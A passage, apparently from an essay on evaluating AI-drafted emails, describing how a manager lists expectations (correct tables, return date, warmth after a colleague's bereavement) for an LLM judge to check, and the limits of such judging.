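| All the tables are correct, and she should know it | Does the draft tell her that every table is correct? |
| She has told me she is back on Monday | Does the draft ask for anything she has already given? |
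| Her father has just died, and we have worked together for years | Is the draft as warm as that calls for? |

The questions about the tables and the return date let the judge check for a hint and a discourtesy by making nearly literal comparisons, which models do well. The question about warmth still requires a feel for tone, so the judge's answer to it is less reliable. A model with access to the email thread could fill in the return date and the funeral by itself, but the manager may be the only one who knows about the tables.

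The manager should list his expectations before he reads the draft, or the draft will shape them. The judge should quote the words at fault for each problem so that he can check the complaint quickly. If the judge finds no problems, that should count for little, because judges often miss the same ones. Choosing a judge from a different model family than the drafting model at least avoids the judge's bias toward its own style. The manager still decides whether to send the draft, and he can also tell when one of his expectations was wrong.

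Experts, crowdworkers and models can agree with one another and still misjudge how recipients will react, so recipients' reactions matter too. For a template, a company can show a sample of drafts to people in the recipient's position and use their reactions to set the judge's thresholds. It can also test the judge with the same matched pairs used to test human reviewers.

None of these studies tested the whole arrangement, and it suits templates better than single notes. For a four-line reply to a colleague, the manager would have to write down that her father has died, that the tables are fine and that she is back on Monday, which is nearly as much work as writing the email himself.
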